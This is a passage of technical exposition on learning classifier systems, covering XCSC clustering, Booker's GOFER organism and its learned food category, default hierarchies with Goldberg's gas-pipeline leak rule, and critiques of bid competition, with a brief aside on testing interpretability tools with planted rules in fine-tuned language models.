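A system that never sees answers or rewards would provide a stronger case for a category that nobody specified. Tammee and colleagues built one in 2006 and 2007 by adapting XCS to clustering, the task of finding groups in unlabelled data. Their system, XCSC, represents each input as a point and each condition as a box. For each variable, the condition stores a centre c and a spread s, and matches values from c − s to c + s.

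XCSC changes XCS only by basing a rule's error on distance instead of reward prediction. Each time a rule matches a point, its error moves towards the distance between the point and the centre of the rule's box. Breeding within sets of matching rules favours boxes that contain many points, and the accuracy requirement limits how far those points can be from the centre. XCSC finds the number of clusters and their boundaries together, whereas many clustering methods need the number in advance, so users run them repeatedly with different numbers.

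The results depended heavily on the error threshold ε₀. When Tammee and colleagues set it as high as 0.1, single rules covered several neighbouring clusters if these were not well separated. For example, if two tight clusters lie at 0.20 and 0.30 on a single variable, a box centred on 0.25 has an error of about 0.05, which counts as perfectly accurate under a threshold of 0.1. Because this box matches the points of both clusters, it also breeds more often than a box around only one of them.

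Their remedy was to set the threshold for each input at 1.2 times the average error of the matching rules, a factor they chose by experiment. If a box around the cluster at 0.20 has an error near 0, and its only competitor is the wide box, with an error of 0.05, the average is about 0.025 and the threshold about 0.03. The wide box then counts as inaccurate. If the wide box is the only matching rule, the threshold is 0.06 and the wide box counts as accurate, so the correction works only once a better rule has appeared.

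No one labels the clusters in XCSC, but the designer still influences them through the distance measure. Stretching one variable's scale can split a cluster, and compressing it can merge two. The clusters summarise the data for a human reader, and no other part of XCSC uses them. In the 1980s, Booker's organism had already passed its learned groupings to a second system that chose actions.

Rules can also be learned from predictions instead of labels. In Stolzmann's Anticipatory Classifier System of 1998, each rule consists of a condition, an action and the sensory state that should follow. A rule that predicts the wrong state becomes more specific, and reward affects only the choice of action. A condition groups situations in which an action has the same result. In the four-state world of the simulated animal, the action "turn towards the food" in any state matching the condition 0# would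 lead to 10, the code for food ahead. The condition 0# would then represent the category "food to one side", learned without any reward for recognising it.

### Regularities that do not fit a condition

The trainer may reward a simple distinction that no small set of conditions can express. Alvarez, Nguyen and colleagues discuss one example, even parity, in *A Layered Learning Approach to Scaling in Learning Classifier Systems*. An input has even parity if its number of 1s is even. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so a rule with any # in its condition is wrong for half the inputs it matches. XCS therefore needs a separate rule for every input, or 2,048 rules for 11 bits even if it keeps only the rules that give the right answer.

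Deciding whether most bits are 1s is nearly as awkward. With seven bits, 1111### is an accurate rule, but so is every other condition that fixes four 1s. There are 35 of these, and all are necessary, because an input with exactly four 1s matches only one of them. The answer "no" needs another 35. With 105 bits, each answer would need about 3 × 10³⁰ conditions, far too many for an observer to read, even though the category takes only a few words to state.

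### Boundaries that adapt

With real-valued inputs, the shape of a condition also limits the categories a single rule can represent. A condition that sets an interval for each variable describes a box, and boxes can only approximate a diagonal boundary in steps. In 2023 Shiraishi and colleagues tested this on a checkerboard rotated by 45 degrees, using a system that let each rule evolve either a sharp or a gradual edge for each variable. It classified 95.77% of points correctly at the end of training, compared with 94.36% for plain boxes. Even on an upright checkerboard, whose squares fit boxes exactly, the box-based system ended with an average of 2,962 rules, so a suitable condition shape does not guarantee a rule set that people can read.

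*Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* allows conditions a wider range of shapes. Two parameters per variable set the ends of an interval, and two more determine whether matching is complete throughout the interval or rises to a peak, which may be off centre. New rules start as boxes, evolution can reshape them, and a further step turns accurate rules back into boxes one variable at a time. On the tilted checkerboard, the system used mostly boxes inside the squares and gradual edges along the diagonals.

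The system had the best average rank of ten rule representations on 25 datasets, 20 of them from real-world domains. It was significantly more accurate than plain boxes on 17 datasets and worse on one. The most striking difference was on a multiplexer with 20 real-valued inputs, where it scored 96.44% after 50 passes through the data and boxes scored 55.36%. After 300 passes, it scored 97.55% and boxes scored 97.05%. Boxes could therefore express the solution even when the search had not yet found it, so a failed search is weak evidence about what a notation can represent.

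Gradual edges also make it harder to treat a category as a set, because an input can match a rule to a degree of 0.3. A vote weighted by these degrees then determines the answer. Rules with sharp edges are easier to read, but they can be narrow. One rule for classifying wines requires the alkalinity of the ash to be between 28.35 and 28.66, and one type of phenol to be between 0.240 and 0.660. A rule this narrow may cover only a few of the 178 wines in the dataset, which would make it closer to a description of those wines than to a category.

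### Rules that compute

Expressing relations between bits takes a richer notation, such as code fragments. These are small program trees, at first no more than two levels deep, with inputs at the leaves and operations where branches join. A single fragment can test whether the first two bits agree, while conditions written with 0, 1 and # need two rules to do so. One system with fragments in its conditions learned the 135-bit multiplexer, while ordinary XCS failed in the same experiment. It still had to learn each problem size from scratch, and larger problems needed more complex trees.

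In *Human-inspired Scaling in Learning Classifier Systems* (2016), Alvarez, Browne and Zhang tried to teach a system the multiplexer's general principle instead. They supplied operations such as logarithms and addition, and divided the problem into five lessons. The system learned to work out the length of the address, extract the address, convert it to a number, find the position of the selected bit and read that bit. It could use each learned solution as a function in later lessons.

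The input 110001 has 6 bits, and the base-2 logarithm of 6, rounded down, is 2, so the first two bits are the address. They are 11, or 3 in decimal. Adding 2, the number of address bits, gives position 5, counting from 0, where the bit is 1. The same steps work for any length. Rules learned on six bits solved samples of the 264-, 521- and 1034-bit problems without further training.

The later study by Alvarez and colleagues extended the method to parity, majority and binary addition, with 18 supplied operations and 15 lessons. Its final multiplexer rule scored 100% on samples of the 8205-bit problem, which would take 16,384 ordinary rules even without counting those for wrong answers. The rule's condition consists entirely of #s, so it matches every input, and all the knowledge is in the THEN part.

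The address is now explicit in the system, as a function that other functions use. People have also now specified this category, by choosing it as a lesson and preparing training examples for it. The system itself found working combinations and ignored supplied operations it did not need, such as rounding up. Alvarez and colleagues (2016) could not tell how much of the success came from dividing up the problem and how much from reusing earlier solutions.

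They also traced one of the 2016 solutions step by step. The trace showed that the function that finds the selected bit's position used its own learned rules and neither of its two inputs, although two large branches of the tree appeared to supply them. Anyone who read the tree as a description of how the system found the address would have included those branches, even though they had no effect on the answer.

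## Booker's organism that learned to recognise food and danger

A category in a rule's condition matters more if other rules respond to it. The fullest early claim that a system learned such categories concerns GOFER, a simulated organism that learned to find food and avoid danger. Booker developed it for a 1982 doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan and published the main results in 1988. One set of rules learned to recognise objects and sent messages to another set, which learned whether the objects were good or bad.

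### The world and its signals

The organism lives on a hexagonal grid whose opposite edges join, so the world has no boundary. The training world contains six food objects and six noxious ones. Each object gives off signals that lose 30% of their intensity with every step away from it, and the organism can detect at least one signal almost everywhere. It has a detector for contact and detectors for signals from straight ahead, the left and the right. Its hunger level rises with every step until it eats.

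Every signal is a string of 16 bits made from a hidden template:

| Object | Template |
|---|---|
| Food | `1111111111******` |
| Noxious object | `0000000000******` |

The 1s and 0s stay the same, and the program picks a random bit for each asterisk whenever the organism samples its surroundings. A food object can therefore give off 64 different signals, usually a different one at each step. The organism never sees the templates, so it has to work out from individual signals that the 64 strings beginning with ten 1s belong together, and what they mean for it.

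Booker's method also allows several templates for one kind of object, with one chosen at random for each signal. Using several templates could have posed problems as hard as the multiplexer, but the experiments in the 1988 paper used only one for each kind.

### What Booker built in and what the organism learned

Booker started with an organism that did not need to learn. Its behaviour followed the biologist Niko Tinbergen's 1951 model of instinct, in which a drive such as hunger primes certain behaviours and a suitable stimulus triggers one of them. By default the organism explored at random. If it was hungry and sensed food, it turned towards the strongest signal and moved. If it sensed a noxious object, it turned away. On contact, it ate the food or escaped from the noxious object.

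In a world with 400 locations and four objects of each kind, Booker's organism never went more than 80 steps without finding food once it was hungry. An organism that only explored at random survived for about 191 steps, assuming that more than 100 steps without food was fatal.

GOFER keeps the routines but has to learn which signals should trigger them. It has two populations of rules, each starting with 200 random rules. Percept rules match signals from the senses. Affect rules ("affect" is psychologists' term for feeling) match the messages that percept rules post, and represent good or bad events. Each rule has a control tag, a bit string that marks the goal the rule is relevant to. Booker chose a string of 0s as the code for seeking food and a string of 1s for avoiding pain.

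Suppose the signal 1111111111010010 arrives and a percept rule with the condition `1111111111######` posts the message m. If an affect rule that matches m has the food-seeking tag and wins its competition, a hungry organism will approach the source. The system therefore has to find a condition that covers food signals, a message that sets them apart from noxious ones, and an affect rule that matches that message and has the right tag.

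| | Built in | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | The routines, and which goal sets off which routine | Nothing |
| Good and bad | The response to touching food or a noxious object | Which signals predict that contact |
| Goals | The two codes | Which affect rules carry each code |
| Structure | Two populations, with every signal passing through both | The conditions and messages that link them |
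| Objects | Signals whose form matches the form of a condition | Which signals belong together |

Contact distinguishes two kinds of object, as reward did in the mushroom example. GOFER had to extend this distinction to signals it received from a distance, which nothing marked as good or bad.

GOFER assigns credit through an internal payoff instead of the bucket brigade. The payoff is the product of a rule's specificity, support and impact. Specificity is the number of 0s and 1s in a matched condition. Support measures how well the rule fits the current situation, so hunger supports rules with the food tag, and contact gives very strong support. Impact is the average specificity and support of the rules that the rule's message activates. The matching rules share the payoff, and a rule's strength is a running average of what it has received. A percept rule can therefore become strong long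 before the organism reaches any food, by describing signals precisely and activating suitable affect rules.

GOFER's two populations also make an intermediate step compulsory, because no rule can go directly from a signal to an action. An object category therefore always has later rules that can respond to it. In the trading program described earlier, by contrast, the shared message m had to reduce the number of rules needed in order to persist. GOFER is evidence that a system can learn categories for an intermediate step built into its design, but not that a system would develop that step by itself.

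### The first failure

During training, the program met the organism's need for food, so mistakes were not fatal. The organism could explore, eat and escape, but it could not yet approach or avoid anything at a distance. Booker recorded what the affect rules recommended and counted an error whenever the recommendation would have been wrong for the current signals and hunger level. An error could be a failure of association, in which a percept activated the wrong affect code, or a failure of attention, in which the organism sensed both kinds of object and responded to the one less relevant to its current need.

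Five organisms ran for 10,000 cycles each. They soon performed better than chance but kept making errors at a steady rate. An observer who saw only the error counts might have concluded that the organisms had partly learned to tell food from danger.

Booker examined the rules and found that all the affect rules with the food-seeking tag had died out. The remaining rules matched messages from both kinds of percept and had similar tags, so the organism signalled "avoid pain" whatever it sensed. This beat chance because avoiding pain was usually the right goal while the program kept the organism fed.

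Booker traced the problem to the timing of the genetic algorithm. It ran whenever the organism touched an object, about once every 19 cycles, and also at a background rate of once every 10 cycles. About two thirds of its runs therefore happened without contact, usually where the organism could sense both kinds of object. In those places, an affect rule that matched both kinds of message did better than a rule that matched only one kind. Once the affect rules no longer distinguished the messages, the system had no way to maintain two different tags, and the tag that was right more often displaced the other.

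If this diagnosis was correct, running the genetic algorithm less often in the background should help. Booker tried running it once every 20 cycles and once every 30, which would reduce the share of runs without contact to about 49% and 39%. Performance improved markedly both times. This supports the diagnosis, but running the algorithm less often also gives the system more time to test rules before deleting them, which could explain some of the improvement.

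### Learning, survival and forgetting

With background runs every 30 cycles, errors fell quickly and steadily. Over the last 1,000 cycles, the organisms averaged one error every 25 cycles, and two of them made none. If there were again five organisms, the other three averaged about one error every 15 cycles. All the remaining errors were failures of attention, so the learned links between percepts and affect codes no longer caused any.

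Some of these errors came from chance in the competition between rules. A rule's level of excitation determined its odds of winning, so when two rules had similar levels, the less excited one won almost as often as the other.

Booker then let the organism that had made the most errors in training use its own affect rules to control when it approached and avoided objects. It ran for more than 700,000 cycles in a difficult environment, with an average hunger level almost identical to that of the organism with inborn recognition. The test covered only one organism, but choosing the worst performer made it more demanding. The test also showed that the learned categories were good enough to guide behaviour, whereas the training runs had measured only the organism's recommendations.

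During the long run, errors came in clusters, separated by long periods without any. As the organism avoided noxious objects, the genetic algorithm copied the rules for recognising them less often, while the food rules kept multiplying and replaced them. A few encounters with noxious objects then quickly restored the missing rules. An observer who inspected the population while these rules were depleted could have concluded that the organism had only a weak category of danger, or none. Booker suggested protecting strong rules from deletion.

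### A food category much wider than food

One organism in the improved runs represented food with two percept conditions. They are easiest to compare when lined up with the template:

| | |
|---|---|
| Food template | `1111111111******` |
| One learned condition | `1#11##111#####1#` |
| The other learned condition | `1#11##111#####0#` |

The learned conditions are identical except in position 15, where one requires a 1 and the other a 0. Together they accept either value, so they match any string with 1s in positions 1, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9. The other ten positions can take any values, so the two conditions match 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings, while the template produces only 64.

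All 64 food signals match one of the two conditions, and no noxious signal matches either, because noxious signals have 0s in all six of those positions. The organism's category therefore separates food from danger perfectly in the training world, which is why Booker called it "a perfectly reasonable solution".

But the category also covers 960 strings that no food object in that world could produce. One is 1011001110000000, which has 0s in positions 2, 5, 6 and 10, where the food template requires 1s. It still matches the second condition, so the percept rule would respond to it as it does to food.

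Nothing in the training world could have corrected this. The world produces 128 different signals, about 0.2% of the 65,536 possible strings, and correct answers on those 128 don't determine how to classify the rest. Even among single conditions, many would classify all 128 correctly. To match every food signal, a condition must have #s in the last six positions and a 1 or # in each of the first ten. To exclude every noxious signal, it needs at least one 1. That leaves 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 such conditions. They range from the template's own condition, which matches 64 strings, to conditions with a single 1, which match 32,768.

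Which of these conditions a system learns depends on its learning algorithm. GOFER rewards specificity, which favours the template's condition. If support and impact were the same, that condition's ten fixed symbols would bring 10/7 the reward of the seven in each learned condition, so the search probably stopped short of the best solution. A version of XCS that lets accurate rules absorb the more specific ones they cover would instead tend towards a condition with a single 1. Both systems could behave perfectly in this world with very different categories of food.

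The division into two conditions may also result from the reward for specificity. Position 15 is random in every signal, so it carries no information about food. But fixing it raises a condition's specificity from six to seven, and a rule loses no strength on signals it fails to match, because the system updates only relevant rules.

This division did affect behaviour. When two food signals arrived together, their fifteenth bits differed half the time, and the signals then excited two separate groups of rules. Each group could receive less excitation than the rules for a noxious object, even though the two groups had more in total. Booker identified this as one cause of the failures of attention. An observer could therefore suspect from these errors that the organism had split its food category, but not that the category was sixteen times too wide.

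### What the second environment could reveal

Booker also moved trained organisms to a new environment, where the food template is printed as `*****1111******` and the noxious one as `*****00000******`. The food template seems to be one character short, probably a fifth 1, which would give food signals 1s in positions 6 to 10, where noxious signals have 0s. All other positions are random, so each kind of object can now produce 2,048 signals, including the original 64.

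Before any new learning, the organism with the two food conditions would recognise one in eight of the new food signals, because positions 7, 8 and 9 always match and positions 1, 3 and 4 are all 1s an eighth of the time. The organism would never mistake a noxious signal for food on an exact match. The table compares its category with three others that are equally perfect in the first world.

| Food category | Strings covered | New food signals matched | New noxious signals matched |
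|---|---|---|---|
| `1111111111######` | 64 | 1 in 32 | None |
| The two learned conditions | 1,024 | 1 in 8 | None |
| `1###############` | 32,768 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| `######1#########` | 32,768 | All | None |

If the missing character is an asterisk instead, only the 1 in 32 changes, to 1 in 64.

The organism's mistaken category would thus transfer better than the correct one, because it ignores positions 2 and 5, whose requirements no longer apply. This was luck, since the training world contained no information about which of the ten constant positions would continue to matter. The condition in the third row is as simple as the one in the fourth, but it depends on a position that has become random.

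When no rule matches a signal exactly, GOFER uses the rules with the best partial match. A noxious signal of the form `1111100000******` matches the original food template in five of its ten fixed positions and the original noxious template in the other five. Booker described such signals as totally ambiguous to a trained organism, which has to learn new rules to deal with them.

Trained organisms made fewer errors in total than untrained ones and learned the new environment much faster. Their old rules contained pieces that the genetic algorithm could reuse, such as the 1s in positions 7, 8 and 9. However, an observer can infer little from this advantage about which food category an organism had learned. Of the 1,023 perfect conditions from the first world, 992 have at least one 1 in positions 6 to 10, so almost any of them would provide useful material.

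Perfect performance in both environments would be more informative, because it would rule out all but 31 of the 1,023 conditions. Those 31 still include conditions that read one bit and conditions that read five. An observer could narrow them down by testing the organism on signals that neither environment produces, and the same kind of test works for other systems.

### Why planted categories help

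These comparisons are possible because Booker wrote the templates. Without them, an observer reading the organism's rules would have no reason to treat a # in position 2 differently from a # in position 12. Position 12 varies at random in food signals, so the # correctly marks it as irrelevant, but position 2 is always 1 in the first world, so the # there means only that the organism did not need to check it.

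Researchers still plant known rules in learned systems to test methods of interpreting them. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, each according to a hidden decision tree that used one to four of ten input fields. They gave an automated analyst ten examples of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of a tool for examining the model's internals. The analyst had to write down the rule, which another program then applied to new cases.

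Zhong and colleagues knew the true rules, so they could check both the analyst's predictions and whether it had named the right fields. For models not trained to explain themselves, the best tool was one that estimates how much each field contributes to a decision. It raised accuracy on new cases from 75.0% to 79.7%, and the score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%. Checking predictions alone would have understated what the tool revealed. In GOFER, by contrast, good performance made the learned category seem closer to the true one than it was.

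Knowing the rules also revealed that some tools were measuring the wrong thing. Scores from the logit lens, a widely used tool, depended mainly on which field was being examined. Whether that field affected the decision explained only about 2% of the variation in the scores. An observer who didn't know which fields mattered could easily have mistaken the scores for evidence about the rule.

A learner may not acquire the exact rule planted in its training data, as the 1,024 strings in GOFER's food category show. Zhong and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept only the models that were more than 95% accurate on validation cases. These models probably match the planted rules closely, but the researchers do not claim that the models store the rules as decision trees. They also warn that success with planted rules may not carry over to harder tasks, where the relevant features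 may be hidden or spread across the input.

Planted categories are also a favourable case because Booker's templates use fixed and free positions, just as the conditions do, so a single condition can describe each kind of object exactly. Booker chose this kind of world, arguing that a learner has a crucial advantage when the structure of its signals reflects the structure of the objects. If food had been any signal with an even number of 1s, no compact condition could have described it.

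Booker put the food category into GOFER's training world, so he expected it and could check whether the organism had found it. The world contained no standard for judging a useful category that he had not put there. *CBM-Bench* (2026) deals with a similar limitation in image classifiers that first identify concepts and then use them to choose a label. The benchmark can score a model's concepts against a list that researchers have supplied, but models that discover their own concepts need different criteria because there is no correct list.

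### What Booker thought remained to be shown

Booker called GOFER's achievements in modelling its world "relatively modest". The organism learned which objects were related to which goals, but not how the objects were related to one another. A fuller model might include the fact that one kind of object is usually found near another. Booker wrote that researchers had yet to show that GOFER could use internal messages for more than one kind of association, and that it was unclear how well the design would handle more complex problems.

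GOFER also did not show that default hierarchies, in which specific rules override a general one, could arise and persist. Its two object categories were separate, with no broader category above them and no exceptions below them. Booker concluded that the explanatory appeal of classifier systems was "still far ahead of our knowledge about how to build them".

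## General rules with exceptions

Many useful categories have exceptions, unlike the two that Booker's organism learned. For example, mushrooms of a certain kind may be safe to eat except for one lookalike. A classifier system can represent such a category as a default hierarchy, which is a general rule (the default) together with more specific rules that override it for the exceptions. Holland counted the "automatic emergence" of these hierarchies among the most important consequences of making rules bid against each other.

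Suppose the inputs have three bits, and the right answer is A for all of them except 111, where it is B. The rules ###:A and 111:B are enough if the second wins whenever both match. If every rule has to be accurate on its own, the task takes four rules: 0##:A, #0#:A, ##0:A and 111:B. The difference grows with the length of the input. With ten bits and a single exception, the hierarchy still needs two rules, but a set of accurate rules needs eleven, because each of the ten inputs with a single 0 needs its own A rule.

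The six-bit multiplexer also needs fewer rules. A default rule that always answers 0, together with the four rules for the answer 1, can replace the eight accurate rules. On its own, the default would be wrong half the time.

In the three-bit example, the system treats seven inputs alike, but neither rule's condition matches exactly those seven. The condition ### matches all eight inputs, and 111 matches only the exception. An observer who read only the general rule would wrongly conclude that the system's category includes all eight.

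### A model that may be wrong

The exact models described earlier had to predict the next state correctly from every state of the world. *Induction* relaxes this requirement. In what the book calls a quasi-morphism, the broad categories' predictions may sometimes be wrong. A second layer of narrower categories covers the cases where they fail, and its predictions replace those of the first layer. The narrower categories can have exceptions too, which require a third layer.

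Advocates of this kind of model claimed that it could reduce the number of states from 2^K to 2^(K/2). For example, if a world has K = 20 yes-or-no properties, a model that distinguishes every combination has 1,048,576 states. If the broad categories depend on only ten of those properties, there are 1,024 categories.

The calculation assumes that half of the properties rarely matter, and it does not count the exceptions. If 1% of the combinations are exceptional and each needs its own rule, the model also needs about 10,500 exception rules, ten times the number of defaults. The total is still far below a million, but it stays close to 1,024 only if the exceptions are very few, fall into groups that a short condition can describe, or occur too rarely to matter.

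Starting from 2^K also overstates how much the hierarchy saves, because accurate rules can use #s too. In the three-bit example, the hierarchy reduces four rules to two, rather than eight states to two.

### How the exception is supposed to win

The hierarchy depends on the auction between rules. In Holland's version, a rule's bid is a constant times its specificity (the number of 0s and 1s in its condition) times its strength, which favours the exception because its condition is more specific. When the exception wins, the default avoids a mistake that would have reduced its strength, so each exception helps its default stay strong. A still more specific rule can correct the exception's own mistakes in the same way.

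By this formula, the condition ### has a specificity of 0 and bids nothing, whatever its strength. So suppose each message starts with a tag bit that is always 1. The default is then 1###:A, with a specificity of 1, and the exception is 1111:B, with a specificity of 4. Let c be 1/8, one of Holland's suggested values, and let every right answer earn 100. The default then bids an eighth of its strength, and the exception bids half.

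Before the exception appears, the default is right on seven of the eight inputs and earns 87.5 on average. Its strength settles around 700, where its average bid equals its average income. The genetic algorithm then produces the exception, which inherits a strength of 600 from its parents. The table shows what happens to the two rules as the eight inputs repeat in a cycle and the highest bidder always wins.

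| | Default's strength | Default's bid | Exception's strength | Exception's bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 700 | 87.5 | 600 | 300 |
| After one round | 761 | 95.1 | 400 | 200 |
| After two rounds | 785 | 98.1 | 300 | 150 |
| After three rounds | 794 | 99.2 | 250 | 125 |
| After five rounds | 799 | 99.9 | 212.5 | 106.3 |

The exception wins every time, but its lead shrinks towards zero because both bids approach 100, the amount each rule receives when it acts. The exception is more specific, so it bids a larger share of its strength, but its strength then settles at a lower level, which cancels the advantage. The exception also helps close the gap by protecting the default, which raises the default's bid from 87.5 to nearly 100.

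If the highest bidder always wins, the exception rule needs only a tiny lead over the default. If the system instead draws winners at random in proportion to their bids, the exception ends up winning only about 52% of the time on its own input. The system is then right about 94% of the time, which is better than the default alone (87.5%) but well short of what the two rules could achieve together.

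An unequal reward does more damage. If a right answer on 111 earns 60 instead of 100, the exception's successive bids are 300, 180, 120 and 90. By the fourth round the default bids about 99, so it wins and gives the wrong answer. It loses some strength for that mistake, but recovers enough over the next seven inputs to bid at least 92. The exception stays at 90 and never acts again, although on 111 it is always right and the default is always wrong. An exception that started with a strength of 100 would bid only 50 and never act.

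### A leak detector for a gas pipeline

Holland cited a doctoral dissertation he had co-supervised, Goldberg's *Computer-Aided Gas Pipeline Operation Using Genetic Algorithms and Rule Learning* (1983), as a concrete example of a default hierarchy. In it, a classifier system controlled a simulated pipeline on an Apple II computer. The system received 14 bits of coarse readings (pressure, flow, rate of pressure change, temperature, season and time of day), plus a two-bit tag. It chose one of four inflow levels, and in some runs it also had to report whether the pipe was leaking.

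These runs started with 60 random rules. Goldberg reserved 40 for the inflow levels and 20 for the two messages "leak" and "no leak", but put no knowledge of leaks into the conditions. A leak drained 250 million cubic feet of gas a day, about five times the winter load and ten times the summer load. No sensor measured the leak directly, but a loss that large made the pressure drop very fast.

In the first run with the genetic algorithm, two of the leak rules came to dominate:

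- If anything, report no leak.
- If the pressure is low and falling very fast, report a leak.

The second rule was not in the starting population. Goldberg judged it ideal for this pipeline because its condition describes exactly what a leak of that size would produce. A comparison run without the genetic algorithm caught more leaks for most of the simulation, but its false alarm rate was worse than random, so counting only the leaks caught would have made the poorer rules look better.

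Goldberg repeated the experiment from a different random population, and the leak rule did not appear. No rule in either of the repeat runs, with or without the genetic algorithm, had a condition that picked out a very fast fall in pressure. Creating one would have required a mutation at one or two particular positions, or a cut at one particular place between two suitable parents. Goldberg blamed the small population. The run with the genetic algorithm still scored better than the run without it and better than random choice, so an observer could not have told from the score alone that the hierarchy was missing.

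The evidence for emergence is thus one success in two attempts, and the conditions favoured the success. The exception, a leak, was a dramatic event with a simple signature. Goldberg also gave 12 points for detecting a leak and at most 6 for good operation without one, reasoning that a rule for an infrequent event needs a larger reward to survive. The three-bit example showed that the relative size of the two rewards can decide whether an exception survives, and Goldberg's choice of rewards favoured the exception.

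The dissertation gives the two leak rules in words, without their strengths or bids, and does not describe an experiment in which one of them was missing. The system's behaviour and the origin of the leak rule both fit a general rule with a learned exception. But an observer can only infer from the system's overall performance how often the leak rule outbid the default.

### Trouble with the auction

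In 1987, Rick Riolo studied how the bucket brigade treats default hierarchies, using rules he had written by hand. If a hand-written hierarchy survives, the bucket brigade can sustain it, but this does not show that a system could discover one. His 1989 experiments dealt with discovery and contributed to the mixed verdict on emergent structure in the early 1990s.

Wilson directly challenged Holland's account in *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered* (1988). In his experiments, the bid competition neither improved performance nor encouraged default hierarchies. He concluded that a rule's specificity should not affect how much strength it gives up. Hierarchies did form under a somewhat different algorithm. Wilson used a simplified classifier system and cautioned that it might not reflect the behaviour of the standard one.

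The three-bit example shows why the size of the payment matters. Suppose both rules pay an eighth of their strength when they win, but specificity still affects their bids. Both strengths then settle near 800, and the exception bids 400 against the default's 100. If the highest bidder wins, the exception now has a large and lasting lead. If the system draws winners at random, the exception wins about 80% of the time on its own input, and overall accuracy rises from 94% to nearly 98%.

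But a fixed bonus for specificity assumes that a rule requiring more information is more likely to be relevant, which Holland called a broad assumption. A specific rule can be specific about the wrong things. In the early 1990s Robert Smith and Goldberg instead tried giving each rule a priority separate from its strength, so that the system could learn which rules should override others.

The economist Justin Smith (2008), in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, models each rule as a trader who buys an input message and hopes to sell an output message. In the standard system the traders are indifferent to risk, so in the long run each bids its average return, however much that return varies. A default rule that earns 100 seven times out of eight and nothing the other time bids the same as a rule that always earns 87.5. Smith concludes that this indifference makes default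 hierarchies unstable, and proposes rules whose bids respond to risk.

Wilson and Goldberg's 1989 critical review listed unsuitable bidding and payment schemes among the main problems of classifier systems, partly because they prevented default hierarchies from forming. Alwyn Barry's 1993 paper on how high-level structure might emerge in these systems still had the word "proposal" in its title. XCS, introduced in 1995, abandoned the kind of fitness that default hierarchies relied on.

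### Why XCS removes the default

XCS bases fitness on accuracy, so it gives very little fitness to a default rule such as ###:A, which is right on seven inputs out of eight. With a reward of 1,000 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rule's prediction averages 875 and its error about 219. With the constants from the earlier multiplexer example, its accuracy is about 2 in 100 million, while 0##:A has an accuracy of 1. The default therefore has almost no chance to reproduce, and XCS moves towards the four accurate rules.

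An exception can't protect the default in XCS either. In Holland's scheme, the exception 111:B protects the default ###:A by winning the auction on input 111, which keeps the default from acting. XCS keeps trying random actions, so it will sometimes answer A to 111 even after it has learned that B is right. ###:A is then in the action set, and its error goes up.

XCS's rule set is less economical but easier to read. Each of the four rules is true by itself, so an observer can read it without checking whether another rule overrides it. For the same reason, an observer cannot use XCS to show that the category "A, with one exception" has any counterpart in the system. Three of the rules describe overlapping groups of inputs that happen to earn the same answer, and the fourth describes a single input.

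*XCS-DH* (2016) tried to restore defaults without restoring the auction. It allows two conditions in one rule and calculates accuracy and fitness only for the whole rule. A default such as ### can then survive in a rule that also contains the exception 111, because XCS never scores the default separately. This avoids having to divide credit between a general rule and the rule that overrides it.

In preliminary tests on several Boolean functions, the system tended strongly to use the extra condition. On some functions it learned more slowly than XCS and needed a larger population, which the study attributes to the larger number of possible rules. It learned faster on a problem that was hard for XCS and particularly well suited to rules with exceptions. These results show that evolution will fill in an exception when the notation has a place for one. They are weaker evidence for Holland's original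 claim that separate rules would come to act as a general rule and its exception without a designer providing for it.

Default rules have worked better in Pittsburgh systems, which evolve complete rule sets. Many of these systems keep their rules in an ordered list and apply the first one that matches. If 111:B comes before ###:A, the system applies the exception to input 111 without any bidding. The search also scores the list as a whole, so the default isn't penalized for errors that an earlier rule prevents.

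Bacardit, Goldberg and Butz (2007) report in *Improving the Performance of a Pittsburgh Learning Classifier System* that default rules emerge by themselves in such lists. Performance then depends on whether the default rule ends up with a suitable answer, so they built a default rule into the notation and compared policies for choosing its answer. Some older systems had an unstated default. For instance, a program that learns only rules for recognising positive examples treats everything else as negative.

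### A hierarchy or an accident

Two rules can look like a default and its exception by chance. The random conditions in Goldberg's pipeline system had a # in about three quarters of their 14 open positions. One condition covers everything another covers only if it has either a # or the same symbol as the other at each position. The probability of this is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125, or about 0.78, for a single position, and about 3% for all 14. If the 20 leak rules were split evenly between the two messages, there were 100 pairs with opposite messages, and either rule in a pair could be the broader one. The starting population would then contain about six apparent hierarchies before any learning.

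A default that matches anything makes nesting even less informative, since every other condition lies inside it. Three signs count in favour of Goldberg's pair: the leak rule arose during learning, both rules prospered together, and the exception corresponds to a real physical difference. Two rules that had merely survived from the random start would lack the first sign and probably the third.

The observer also needs to know how the system resolves conflicts. A printout containing ###:A and 111:B could come from Holland's system, from an ordered list or from XCS. In an ordered list, the pair is a hierarchy if 111:B comes first, but if ###:A comes first, 111:B never acts. In XCS, ###:A is probably a leftover awaiting deletion, with too little fitness to influence any decision. In Holland's system, whether the pair is a hierarchy depends on the rules' bids when both match, and the table above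 shows how quickly these bids can change. A record of which rule won when both matched is therefore better evidence than the rules' final strengths.

Some overlapping rules conflict without either being an exception to the other. In one of Goldberg's runs without leaks, the strongest rule set the inflow to its maximum when the inlet pressure was low. The next strongest set it to its minimum when the pressure was either rising moderately or falling extremely fast. Both rules match when the pressure is low and rising moderately, but their actions are opposite. Each rule also matches cases that the other doesn't, so whichever one wins is not an exception to a broader rule.

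Holland's account also implies that the exception should raise the default's income, which an observer can measure. In the three-bit example, the default earns 100 each time it acts while the exception is working, and an average of 87.5 without it. If deleting the exception leaves the default's income unchanged, the exception was not protecting the default. Another rule may have been handling the exception's cases, or those cases may not have occurred during the test.

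The last possibility is easy to overlook. Goldberg's second rule covered an extremely fast fall in pressure only because one condition happened to group that reading with a moderate rise. Such a fall never occurred in normal operation, so that run never tested the rule's response to it. In the leak runs, the same reading was the sign of a burst pipe.

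## Internal messages that stand for something not in view

Sometimes the right action depends on something no longer in view. A system with a message list can handle this if one rule posts a message while the thing is in view and another rule responds to the message later. Holland (2006) describes the agents in complex adaptive systems, such as cells, in the same IF/THEN terms and points out that an agent's act "may itself be a signal". What an internal message stands for depends on when a rule posts it and what other rules do in response, so its bits need not resemble anything in the world.

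### Remembering one letter

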